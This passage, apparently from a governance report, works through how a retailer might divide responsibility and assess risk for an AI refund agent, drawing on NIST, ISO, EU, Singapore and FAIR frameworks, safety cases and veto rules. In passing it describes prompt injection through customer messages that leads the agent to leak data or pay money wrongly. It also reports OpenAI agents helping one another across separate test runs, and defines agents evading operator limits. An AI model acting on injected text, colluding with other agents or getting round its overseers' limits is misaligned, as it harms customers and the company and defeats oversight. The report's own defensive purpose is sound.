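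She can't control everything her decision depends on, though. When she accepted a possible loss of $60,000, she assumed staff would stop a theft within four hours. Trellix's respondents said detecting an insider incident took about seven hours and responding took another eight. At $15,000 an hour, a 15-hour theft would cost $225,000, more than twice the board's limit. She should have checked the assumption, but only the people who watch for attacks can speed up the response.

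The CISO knows more about attacks and can cancel credentials. Companies increasingly treat agents as part of the CISO's existing job, and 78% of Trellix's respondents count AI agents and machine identities as insider risks. But a CISO doesn't decide what an agent is for, can't tell whether a $900 sofa refund follows the policy, and may not know that the agent exists.

If the CISO must answer for every agent but can't refuse any, she will take the blame for other people's decisions. A veto would solve that problem, but it would also give her a good reason to refuse agents that the company ought to use, because she would bear the blame for a loss and get none of the savings.

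The product team knows the agent best and can repair it. The team should answer for faults that reasonable testing would have found, such as a tool that accepts another customer's order number. But it has no authority to accept a loss on the retailer's behalf, and it may work for a supplier. Like some of the IBM developers, it may also see some risks as another team's job. A model update could also change the agent's behaviour through no fault of the team.

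Naming an owner for each agent keeps people from assuming that someone else is in charge. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a list of all agents that records who deployed each one, what data it can access and who can shut it off. It also advises companies to put in writing who may approve an agent and how much autonomy it may have, and then to rehearse an incident. If people need more than a minute to say who owns the response, companies should fix that first.

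Naming an owner doesn't give that person any power over the system. If the retailer names a junior analyst who can't pause the agent, lower its limits or get the product team's attention, it has only decided whom to blame if something goes wrong. An owner can also miss problems that involve several agents. OpenAI's agents helped one another across separate test runs, so someone responsible for a single run would have seen only part of what was happening. A security team that monitors all the agents is more likely to notice such problems.

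*Infosecurity Magazine* argues that written records protect a CISO because they can show that the company took reasonable care. That may well be true in court, although no court has yet decided a major case on executives' liability for an autonomous agent's actions. Records help much less during an attack if nobody has practised using them. To practise, the retailer could raise a false alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long the agent keeps issuing refunds.

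For the refund agent, the best choice is probably a named owner who works for the head of customer service and can pause the agent or lower its limits without asking permission. The head of customer service would still answer for approving the agent and for giving its owner enough time and authority. The security officer would answer for the credentials and the speed of the response, and the product team for faults it should have found.

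Under this division, people can argue about who was responsible after a loss, since one theft might involve a loosely restricted credential, a slow response and an untested tool. To prevent the same argument during the theft, the owner alone should have the duty to find out who is dealing with each alarm and to pause the agent if nobody is. She needs a deputy for nights and holidays. If she leaves the company and nobody replaces her, the agent's payment credential should expire.

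## What the main risk assessment frameworks ask of each group

The retailer can base its division of duties on frameworks published by governments, standards bodies and private companies. These set out who should examine an AI system, what they should look for and what they should write down. Most are voluntary, and none covers everything the four groups want to know about the refund agent.

### General frameworks from NIST and ISO

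The best known is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US agency released in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI. NIST sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern: leaders set policies, assign roles and take responsibility for decisions about risk.
- Map: a team describes what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm.
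- Measure: testers analyse those risks and track them over time.
- Manage: managers decide which risks to treat first, act on them and prepare to switch the system off if necessary.

At the retailer, the head of customer service would do most of the governing and managing, and the product team would do most of the measuring. Everyone has to contribute to mapping, because the product team knows the agent's six steps, the security officer knows that the database credential opens every record, and the clerks know what happens to a customer whose refund never arrives.

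NIST doesn't say how much risk is too much. The retailer could work through all four functions and still settle on a refund limit of $5,000. The framework also predates most agents. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and is now revising the framework. Part of the revision is political, since NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists a federal instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and equity. Removing them might change which harms an organisation thinks to map, but it wouldn't address credentials.

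ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers similar topics, but an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control a kind of work. Top management must set an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks to the organisation and, separately, an AI system's possible effects on people and society. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

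The separate assessment of effects on people would help the retailer, because it records a wrongly refused refund as a saving in its accounts. But the certificate covers the management system and provides little information about any one agent. An auditor would ask whether the retailer has a process for assessing its agents' access, whether staff followed it, and who signed the result. If the head of customer service had assessed the unlimited payment credential and accepted it in writing, the retailer might well keep its certificate.

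### The argument over technical controls

Security specialists complain that such frameworks don't cover everything they need, according to a Help Net Security article on a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 provide for risk committees and documentation, but they don't specify controls such as validating the details of a tool call, logging prompt injections or testing whether a group of agents stays contained. For the refund agent, software validating a tool call would check the order number and amount in "refund order 4417, $60" before any money moves.

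One argument for general frameworks is that they exist to organise responsibility, and companies already have other documents for technical controls. NIST takes this approach in its draft profile on cybersecurity and AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile gives business leaders and technology teams a common language for setting goals, without replacing existing security frameworks.

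The reply is partly right, because software can reject refunds above $200 only after someone with the authority to set that limit has done so, and a list of technical controls won't identify that person. The complaint is also fair, because a company can assign every responsibility correctly and still have an agent with an unlimited credential. The retailer needs both kinds of document. The consortium has an interest in saying that the general ones fall short, since it promotes its own, more technical standard.

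AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor can certify an agent against it after technical tests. Testers would try to make the retailer's refund agent misbehave, whereas an ISO auditor would mostly read the retailer's records. The product team and the security officer would do most of the work to prepare for the tests.

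Sanmi Koyejo, the Stanford researcher who said nobody had compared incident rates under the two approaches, also says AIUC-1 is still in early adoption. He reports that early users of such technical standards get through procurement faster and have less trouble deploying agents in regulated industries. Those are good commercial reasons to seek a certificate, but they don't show that certified agents cause less harm.

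Lists of technical threats also have gaps. Chang and colleagues at Cisco compared several on seven points and found that OWASP's lists and NIST's catalogue of attacks each covered multi-agent systems and tools only partly. MITRE ATLAS, another catalogue of attacks on AI, did not cover them at all. Cisco's own framework received a full "yes" on all seven points, but a company can be expected to rate its own work favourably.

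### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST seems to accept that agents need more specific guidance, because it is writing several kinds. In February 2026 it began the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments that companies and other groups sent NIST at its request. Many wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, narrow permissions and a way to revoke them at machine speed. They agreed that NIST's existing guideline on digital identity is a good foundation but incomplete for agents. The summary also rejects "the model will refuse" as a control, which is the security officers' position too.

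NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes the set of documents closest to what a security officer wants. SP 800-53 is NIST's large catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular kind of system. NIST has proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. When it updated the project's page in October, the only overlay it offered for download was an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a program that forecasts demand.

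The cybersecurity profile is also a draft. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and it gives each security outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3. Collins (2025) reported in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* that NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026. In November NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and defences against them, and is taking comments until 18 December. The retailer's security officer can use these drafts to check her list of threats, but she can't yet cite a finished set of NIST controls for the refund agent.

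In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued the finished document *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents.

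Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this leaves organisations affected by a rogue agent exposed, and that the practices do not cover the identities, tokens and access grants that an agent might use. One of the ten practices does concern coordination with affected parties, but it is mainly for the organisation running the agent, so a company in Hugging Face's position would learn more about what to expect from that organisation than about what to do itself.

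### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework, which is also voluntary, addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

An organisation starts by using IMDA's factors for impact and likelihood to decide whether a task suits an agent at all. The refund agent does badly on impact and moderately well on likelihood:

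| Factor | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Impact: tolerance for error | Fairly low, because it pays out money |
| Impact: sensitive data | Can read every customer's record |
| Impact: scope of actions | Few tools, but one of them moves money |
| Impact: reversibility | Payments and emails are hard to take back |
| Likelihood: autonomy | Low, with six steps in a fixed order |
| Likelihood: task complexity | Moderate, since it must interpret a policy |
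| Likelihood: outside parties | Someone else trained and updates the model |
| Likelihood: system complexity | Low, with one agent |
| Both: external systems | Reads text from customers and writes back to them |

IMDA gives no weights or scores, so two managers could fill in the table identically and disagree about the result. The table does show the retailer where to start. The retailer can't do much about the agent's need to read customers' messages, but it can reduce the agent's access to records and the amount the agent can pay.

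IMDA describes how one company turned such factors into rules. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It takes no part in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The scheme works partly because nearly all the common requests can be reversed, which isn't true of refunds.

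IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. It also recommends, as a rule of thumb, that people give an agent no more permissions than they have themselves. If a supervisor who may approve refunds up to $1,000 had set up the retailer's agent, giving it a credential with no limit would have broken that rule. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, IMDA advises organisations to test restrictions by attempting forbidden actions. At PocketOS, such a test might have revealed how much the token allowed.

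IMDA's division of duties fits three of the groups in the retailer's argument and adds the agent's users:

- Key decision makers set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the route for escalating problems.
- Product teams design the agent, test it before release, monitor it afterwards and teach people how to use it.
- Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections, attack the agent to find weaknesses and study how an intruder might use it.
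- Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

The business owner therefore decides which records the agent may read, and the security officer works out how to enforce that. IMDA's framework includes model developers in the wider supply chain, but it can do little about them except advise the retailer on what to ask for. It also calls for approval at important steps and checks on the people who approve. It leaves "organisations" to accept residual risk, without specifying who should sign off on it.

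### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these frameworks that carries fines. It would apply if the retailer used its agent to serve customers in the EU. The Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. If the retailer built its own refund agent, it would be both. If it bought the agent from a supplier, the supplier would normally be the provider and the retailer the deployer. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

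In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed its most demanding rules. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (new wording since July 2026) | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation of general-purpose models | Model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers and, in some cases, deployers |
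| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on generated content, for systems already on the market before August | Providers |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed purposes | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Providers and deployers |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* stresses that the transparency duties went ahead on time. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the duty to mark content covers text as well as images and sound. The refund agent's provider therefore has to make sure customers know they are writing to a machine, and probably has to mark the agent's replies. The retailer must also take steps to improve its clerks' understanding of AI, though the amended Act doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

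Most of the Act's rules on testing, oversight and records apply only to high-risk systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy, or because it serves a listed purpose, such as employment decisions, credit scoring or insurance pricing. Handling refunds is not a listed purpose. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* confirms that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk.

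The high-risk class therefore doesn't depend on what the agent's credentials allow. An agent that only ranks job applicants may be in the class, while one that can empty the retailer's account is not. This suits a law concerned with people's safety and rights, but it means the retailer can't use a "not high-risk" classification to judge its own exposure.

A small change in the agent's job could make it a high-risk system. Suppose the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may pay for a sofa in instalments. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the credit category excludes systems used only for customer service, and the refund agent would no longer qualify for that exclusion. The draft guidelines assess an agentic system as a whole, so the retailer might not avoid the high-risk class by calling the credit check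 a separate part. Having a clerk approve each decision wouldn't change the classification either, because high-risk systems are already required to have human oversight.

From December 2027, Article 16 of the Act would require the provider of such a credit agent to put it through a conformity assessment, register it, affix a CE mark and correct faults. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the retailer, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and tell customers that it uses AI in decisions about them. It would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the retailer had reason to think that the agent presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities, which settles part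 of the argument about stopping on suspicion for high-risk systems.

### FAIR and the price of a risk

None of the frameworks so far would tell the head of customer service what the refund agent's risks are worth in dollars. FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a method for estimating that. Its basic formula is:

risk = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

The frequency of losses is in turn the number of attempts a year multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose thieves try to misuse the payment credential 36.5 times a year and 1% of attempts succeed. That gives 0.365 thefts a year, or one every thousand days, as before. At $1.2 million each, these thefts cost an average of $438,000 a year, the same as the agent's wrong refunds.

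Analysts who use FAIR usually enter a range for each quantity and have a computer simulate thousands of years, so they can see how losses vary as well as the average. Even with the single figures above, simulating 10,000 years would show how the two risks differ. Wrong refunds would cost between about $428,000 and $448,000 in nearly every year. Theft would cost nothing in about 6,900 of the years, $1.2 million in about 2,500 and at least $2.4 million in roughly 500. If the owner's hourly cap held each theft to $60,000, the expected loss from theft would fall to about $22,000 a year.

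The method combines what each group knows. The security officer estimates how often people will attack and how often they will succeed, the product team supplies the error rate, and the finance department estimates what each loss would cost. When the groups disagree, they can at least see which number they disagree about. But the attack figures are still guesses, even though running them through a simulation can make them look like measurements.

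FAIR also counts losses to whoever commissions the analysis. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the analysts include compensation, fines and lost business, but not the customer's fear that the stranger will turn up. FAIR therefore can't replace the ISO standard's assessment of effects on people.

### The six frameworks applied to the refund agent

| Framework | What the retailer would do | Who would do it | Model's abilities | Access and credentials | Authority to act |
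|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Map, measure and manage the agent's risks | Leaders, product team, security officer | In general terms | In general terms | Assigns roles |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Keep up a documented cycle of assessments and reviews | Top management, then each team | In general terms | In general terms | Assigns roles |
| EU AI Act | Tell customers that they are dealing with AI, mark its text, train staff | Provider and deployer | Model developer only | No | No |
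| IMDA's framework | Weigh impact and likelihood, narrow the permissions, set approval points | Decision makers, product team, security team, users | Through tests of the agent | Yes | Yes |
| AIUC-1 | Pass technical tests of the agent and its limits | Product team, security officer | Through tests of the agent | Yes | Partly |
| FAIR | Estimate yearly losses in dollars | Security officer, product team, finance, business owner | No | Only as a source of loss | No |

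The EU AI Act entries apply to this agent; a high-risk system would have a "yes" or "partly" in all three columns. If the retailer had time for only one of the six frameworks, Singapore's would suit it best, because it covers access and authority together and sets out what each team should do. The retailer would still need FAIR or something like it to set the refund limit.

### What falls between the frameworks

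The retailer can read the model developer's system card, but not the test tasks, the failures or the internal debate about them. Developers' own frameworks also focus on catastrophes. The EU AI Act requires model developers to document a model's abilities and limits for companies that build systems on it, while protecting trade secrets. The retailer receives these documents if it built the agent itself, but if it bought the agent, they go to the supplier.

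For high-risk systems, the amended Act also requires the provider and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get, and a breach can lead to a fine. No similar rule covers an ordinary refund agent. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally hand over documentation and explain known failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system in this way. A retailer that added credit decisions to a supplier's refund agent despite such a restriction might have to prove the agent's safety with almost no help.

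IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for disclosures, narrow credentials and logs of tool calls, and to limit what they use the agent for if they don't get them. This is sensible, but a single retailer has little bargaining power over OpenAI or Google. The retailer can restrict the agent's access without anyone's permission, which may help it more than a promise of openness.

The groups' duties to one another are also unclear when an incident occurs. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incident management in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on notifying customers of incidents and on vendors' responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the division of duties among model developers, deployers and users still needs clarifying.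 If a model update made the refund agent more generous, the retailer might discover the problem through its own losses before the developer notified it.

Some incidents don't fit any definition. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent gets around its operator's limits by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. If the refund agent sends out a stranger's address because of hidden text in a message, the definition doesn't apply, because an attacker told it to. If the agent mixed up two records, it may not have broken any limit that anyone had set. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one set of guidance for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for misuse and malfunction. If it issues both, the clerk who discovers the leak would have to find its cause before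 knowing which set to follow.

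## How the assessments can be combined into one decision

If the retailer had one plan for leaked addresses, the clerk could follow it without first finding out how they leaked. Planning around failures also gives the four groups something to agree on. They may argue about models, credentials and authority, but none of them wants the refund agent to pay large sums to the wrong people.

### A written safety plan

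In *How to deploy AI safely*, Yonatan Zunger, Microsoft's deputy CISO for AI, accepts that things can always go wrong. He calls a deployment safe if people understand as many possible failures as they can, have a plan for each, and are ready for surprises. He warns of disaster when the security team calls something a privacy problem, the privacy team calls it a security problem, and neither deals with it.

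His remedy is a written plan, which a team can produce in four steps:

1. Describe the system and the problem it is meant to solve, so that later readers can follow the rest.
2. List what could go wrong anywhere in the business process, including with the people in it.
3. Write a plan for each failure. The team might change the system, have another part of the process compensate, or make sure that someone can detect the failure and respond.
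4. Keep revising the list and the plans from the first idea until the system shuts down.

A reviewer then asks whether the plan covers everything that might go wrong, surprises included, and whether the proposed solutions make sense.

For the second step, Zunger lists errors that are common in decisions by both people and AI. One is misinterpreting data. The retailer's policy might allow returns within 30 days of delivery while the order record holds the dispatch date. An agent that counted from that date would refuse some customers who were in time. Another error is omission, as when the agent's summary for a reviewer leaves out an earlier refund on the same order.

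He also suggests imagining the AI replaced by a room full of well-intentioned but inexperienced new hires. This is a good way to find honest mistakes, but it misses deliberate harm, such as emptying the account. Microsoft's chief executive tells companies to assume that a model is compromised, so the retailer should also ask what one of those new hires could do if bribed.

Zunger advises groups that disagree to write test cases and have several people judge them separately. If the head of customer service would refund a scratched table and the product team would not, the policy is unclear, and a better model won't fix that. They should revise the policy's wording until their answers match.

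### One failure, drawn as a bow-tie

Bow-tie analysis, which the IBM developers used when Lee and colleagues interviewed them, examines one failure from the plan in detail. The team writes the failure in the middle of a diagram. It lists the causes and the preventive controls against them on one side, and the consequences and the protective controls that would reduce the harm on the other.

The retailer puts "money is paid to the wrong person at scale" in the middle.

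| Possible cause | Who knows most about it | Preventive control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the policy or opens the wrong record | Product team | The customer's login selects the record; a person approves refunds above $100 |
| A customer hides instructions in a message | Model developer and security officer | The retailer picks a model that resists such attacks well; the payment service checks the order, the amount and any earlier refund |
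| Someone steals the payment credential | Security officer | Each token expires within minutes and covers one order |
| A model update changes the agent's behaviour | Product team | The team repeats its tests before switching |
| A tired reviewer approves bad refunds | Head of customer service | The retailer plants false requests to measure what reviewers catch |

| Possible consequence | Who knows most about it | Protective control |
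|---|---|---|
| Losses grow by the hour | Finance | A cap of $15,000 an hour |
| Nobody notices overnight | Security officer | An alarm, and a named owner or deputy who can pause the agent |
| Honest customers wait during a pause | Head of customer service | Clerks take over urgent cases |
| Nobody can tell which payments were wrong | Product team | The agent has its own identity and a complete log |

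The diagram includes both the developers' better model and the security officer's tighter permissions, so the retailer doesn't have to choose between them. The groups had argued mostly about how much the agent could pay, but describing the failure as paying "the wrong person" leads them to ask where the money goes. The payment service could return money only to the card or account that paid for the order, and send requests for any other destination to a reviewer. This would make it much harder for a thief with a stolen credential to send himself money.

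A diagram full of controls can mislead because it doesn't show whether they work. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to judge this. Several of the retailer's controls also depend on the same payment service, so one wrong setting could disable them all at once. The security officer should therefore attempt a $5,000 refund, a second refund on one order and a payment to a stranger's card, and confirm that the service rejects all three.

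### The safety case

A safety case turns the assessment results into an argument that others can challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties that argument to the setting in which the system will run, so a safety case for handling refunds wouldn't cover credit decisions. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

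The author states a claim, gives an argument for it, and then supplies the evidence the argument relies on. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for offering only evidence to support its claim that there is no risk of novel cyberattack. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why the evidence is enough. At the retailer, a record of the $15,000 setting doesn't prove that an incident will cost less than $100,000, because the cost also depends on how long the incident lasts.

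The board's three limits supply the retailer's main claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds stay below 1.5% of requests | The trial resembled ordinary work, and its error rate was well below the limit | 140 wrong refunds in 14,000 checked requests |
| No single incident costs more than $100,000 | The cap limits how fast money can leave, and the alarm limits how long | Rejected test payments; a timed drill at night |
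| No incident exposes large numbers of records | The agent can open only the record of the customer who has logged in | Failed attempts to open other records |

The product team's trial supports the first claim. If the week was typical, the true error rate is probably between about 0.8% and 1.2%. The trial provides almost no evidence about theft, so the second claim also needs evidence from the security officer's test payments and the business owner's drill. The model developer's figure of 99.79% resistance to prompt injection suggests that few attacks will succeed, but the second and third claims should hold even if that figure is wrong.

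Since autumn 2026, OpenAI has required safety cases for research jobs that use agents. Its September guidelines add a useful step in which another team member writes a dissent report, pointing out holes in the case and giving an independent view of the risk, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team must respond. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts, and not later use by staff or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A retailer can still borrow the idea of a dissent report.

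Suppose a finance clerk writes the dissent for the refund agent. In the first draft of the case, the alarm goes off when refunds reach the hourly cap of $15,000. She points out that genuine refunds run at about $5,000 an hour, so a fault or theft that cost another $9,000 an hour would not set it off. Over a 60-hour weekend the loss would be $540,000, which would make the second claim false.

The retailer therefore sets the alarm to go off when refunds run $4,000 above the usual figure for that hour. Finance also checks all new refunds every morning, including weekends. A loss too slow to trigger the alarm could then last at most 24 hours and cost just under $96,000, which is within the board's limit.

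OpenAI also wants training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a similar rule would help the retailer limit faster losses. The retailer should require more than an acknowledgement, because in September an OpenAI reviewer acknowledged an alert and the run continued anyway. The retailer's payment service could block the agent's credential unless the owner confirms within 30 minutes that the refunds are genuine. This should stop a fast theft well before the four hours assumed in the earlier $60,000 estimate.

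### Decision rights

Even with a good safety case, a company still has to decide who may act on it. Companies often use a RACI matrix, a table that shows who is responsible for a task, who is accountable, whom to consult and whom to inform. For an agent, it is more useful to name who can propose, review and approve a change, and who can stop the system.

| Decision | Proposes | Reviews | Approves | Can halt |
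|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent within the agreed limits | Product team | Security officer and finance | Head of customer service | Any clerk, the agent's owner, the security officer |
| Switch to a new model version | Product team | Security officer | The agent's owner | The same people |
| Raise a limit or add a tool | The agent's owner | Product team, security officer and finance | Head of customer service | The same people |
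| Restart after a pause | The agent's owner | Finance, if money was lost | Product team and security officer together | The same people |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. The September guidelines, however, let the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run.

The usual argument for vetoes is that advice is easy to ignore under pressure. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the launch but couldn't veto it. The essay also supports letting each of several groups stop everything in an emergency. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would ideally give the board and technical staff a veto too, so that one level of management isn't the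 only group with that power.

The stakes are lower with a refund agent than with a spacecraft, and a security officer with an unlimited veto would have little reason to approve anything. The retailer could therefore let her block the agent only when she can show that it breaks one of the board's limits. If she thinks a permitted risk is unwise, she records her objection and the head of customer service decides.

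### The decision on the refund agent

The head of customer service approves the agent for six months, provided the new controls are working before it starts. The payment credential lets the agent refund up to $100 per order without a person's approval, and only to the card or account that paid. The database credential lets it open only one record at a time. The hourly cap and the alarm are in place, a reviewer approves larger refunds, and a named owner and her deputy share the on-call duty. Reviewing 300 requests a day costs about $83 in wages, a small fraction of the $3,400 the agent saves each day.

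Some risk remains:

| Residual risk | Likely size | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine wrong refunds | Up to 20 a day, about $1,200 | Head of customer service |
| A theft or fault that pays many people wrongly | Rare, and just under $96,000 at most if the controls work | Head of customer service, within the board's limit |
| Customers wrongly refused | Unknown until someone reviews a sample | Head of customer service, after the first month's sample |
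| One customer's details sent to another | Rare, one record at a time | A senior manager who doesn't benefit from the savings |

A senior manager outside her department has to accept the last risk because the harm would fall on customers while the savings go to her budget.

In safety engineering, the risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues say developers should document everything they did about the risk beforehand. That record will be useful if a new manager asks a year later why the limit is $100.

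The approval also needs an end date. Arvidsson argues in *What Happens to the No?* (2026) that most organisations have a risk-acceptance process on paper but in practice rely on hallway conversations and comment threads that are lost when a project closes. He recommends following aviation's minimum equipment list, which governs when an aircraft may fly with a faulty instrument and requires explicit conditions, a named owner and an expiry date.

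Any of these events would reopen the refund agent's approval early:

- the product team wants to change the model, the tools or the agent's purpose
- a weekly sample finds wrong refunds on more than 1.5% of requests
- a drill or a real alarm goes unanswered for 30 minutes
- the named owner leaves
- someone finds a flaw in the payment service
- the agent starts requesting far more refunds that the service has to block

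The last item follows a suggestion by thezvi, who would count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. If the agent requested 40 refunds of $5,000 in a week and the service blocked them all, the retailer would lose nothing, but it would learn that an attacker had got past the model or that the model had changed.

### A disagreement that remains

Suppose the security officer wants to stop the agent from making payments between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., when few people are watching. A slow theft could then go on for only 12 hours between morning checks, which would halve the largest possible loss to about $48,000. But if a quarter of requests arrive at night, 500 customers a day would have to wait until morning.

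If there is one large theft every thousand days, as guessed earlier, the night-time stop would save about $48 a day on average, but customers would wait overnight about 500,000 times for each theft it made smaller. The head of customer service thinks this is absurd. The security officer replies that the theft rate is a guess, that attackers' tools are improving, and that customers can wait a night for $60.

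They agree on every number except the frequency of thefts, but even a perfect estimate of that wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because one cares more about the worst day and the other about ordinary days. British safety regulation has a test for such cases, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the risk owner to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Whoever wants to stop adding safeguards has to justify stopping, but someone still has to decide what counts as grossly disproportionate.

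I think the head of customer service is right about the night-time stop, because the loss is within the board's limit and falls on the retailer. I would side with the security officer if the disagreement were about copying every customer's record.

The problem is worse for model developers. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and so would the expected loss. In that case, multiplying likelihood by severity can't help anyone choose between safeguards.

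### What can go wrong with the methods

The most common objection is that the documents become a formality. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for producing a safety case to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence from the start of development until the system's retirement. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because its test flights didn't crash.

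That reply describes good practice, which a company in a hurry may not follow. Parts of the refund agent's safety case would be hard to fake, such as whether the service rejected the $5,000 test payment and whether someone answered the alarm at 2 a.m. A hazard log, which lists each hazard and who is dealing with it, also makes it obvious when nobody has updated an entry for months. OpenAI's guidelines hold the leader of a training run accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

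Lists of known dangers can also make people forget the unknown ones. thezvi worries that OpenAI's guidelines could have this effect, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The refund agent's hourly cap gives some protection against unknown dangers, because it limits losses even from causes nobody thought of.

Averaging the assessments into one score can hide a serious fault that only one person has seen. Suppose the product team rates the agent's risk at 1 out of 5, finance and the head of customer service each rate it at 2, and the security officer rates it at 5 because of the unlimited credential. The average is 2.5, the same as for an agent that two people rate at 2 and two at 3. The retailer should require the agent to meet each of the board's limits separately, and ask anyone whose rating is far from the others to explain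 it.

Reviews also slow work down. OpenAI admits that its new requirements delay model releases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and research delays, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Each week of delay costs the retailer $23,800 in lost savings, while thefts through the original unlimited credential would cost an average of $8,400 a week. A review that took months could therefore cost more than the thefts it prevented. The retailer could first narrow the two credentials, which takes much less time, and then let the agent handle refunds up to $100 while the groups finish the rest of the assessment.

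Companies with many agents can save time by focusing mostly on the risky ones. Nancy Wang of 1Password told Help Net Security that agents with access to sensitive data or live systems need continuous testing and stricter reviews, while periodic sampling is enough for others. She recommends automatically running a standard series of attacks after every change to a model or its instructions, so that experts only need to examine what has changed. Sanmi Koyejo's laboratory at Stanford found that choosing attacks automatically reduced the computation needed for such tests by 42% to 58% compared with simpler approaches.

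### Whether combined reviews reduce incidents

Nobody has shown that companies which combine their assessments in this way have fewer incidents. Koyejo said in March 2026 that controlled comparisons don't yet exist for technical standards, and this applies at least as strongly to joint reviews. Lee and colleagues later found that developers couldn't reliably tell whether their own safeguards worked, which suggests that many companies lack even the measurements such a comparison would need.

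Older industries haven't settled the question either, despite using safety cases for decades. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) calls the evidence inconclusive and gives two reasons from Sujan and Habli. Safety cases are most common where accidents are severe but rare, so there are few accidents to count. Preparation also varies so much between fields that results are hard to compare. Sujan and Habli are optimistic about safety cases for digital health, but only alongside "far-reaching structural changes".

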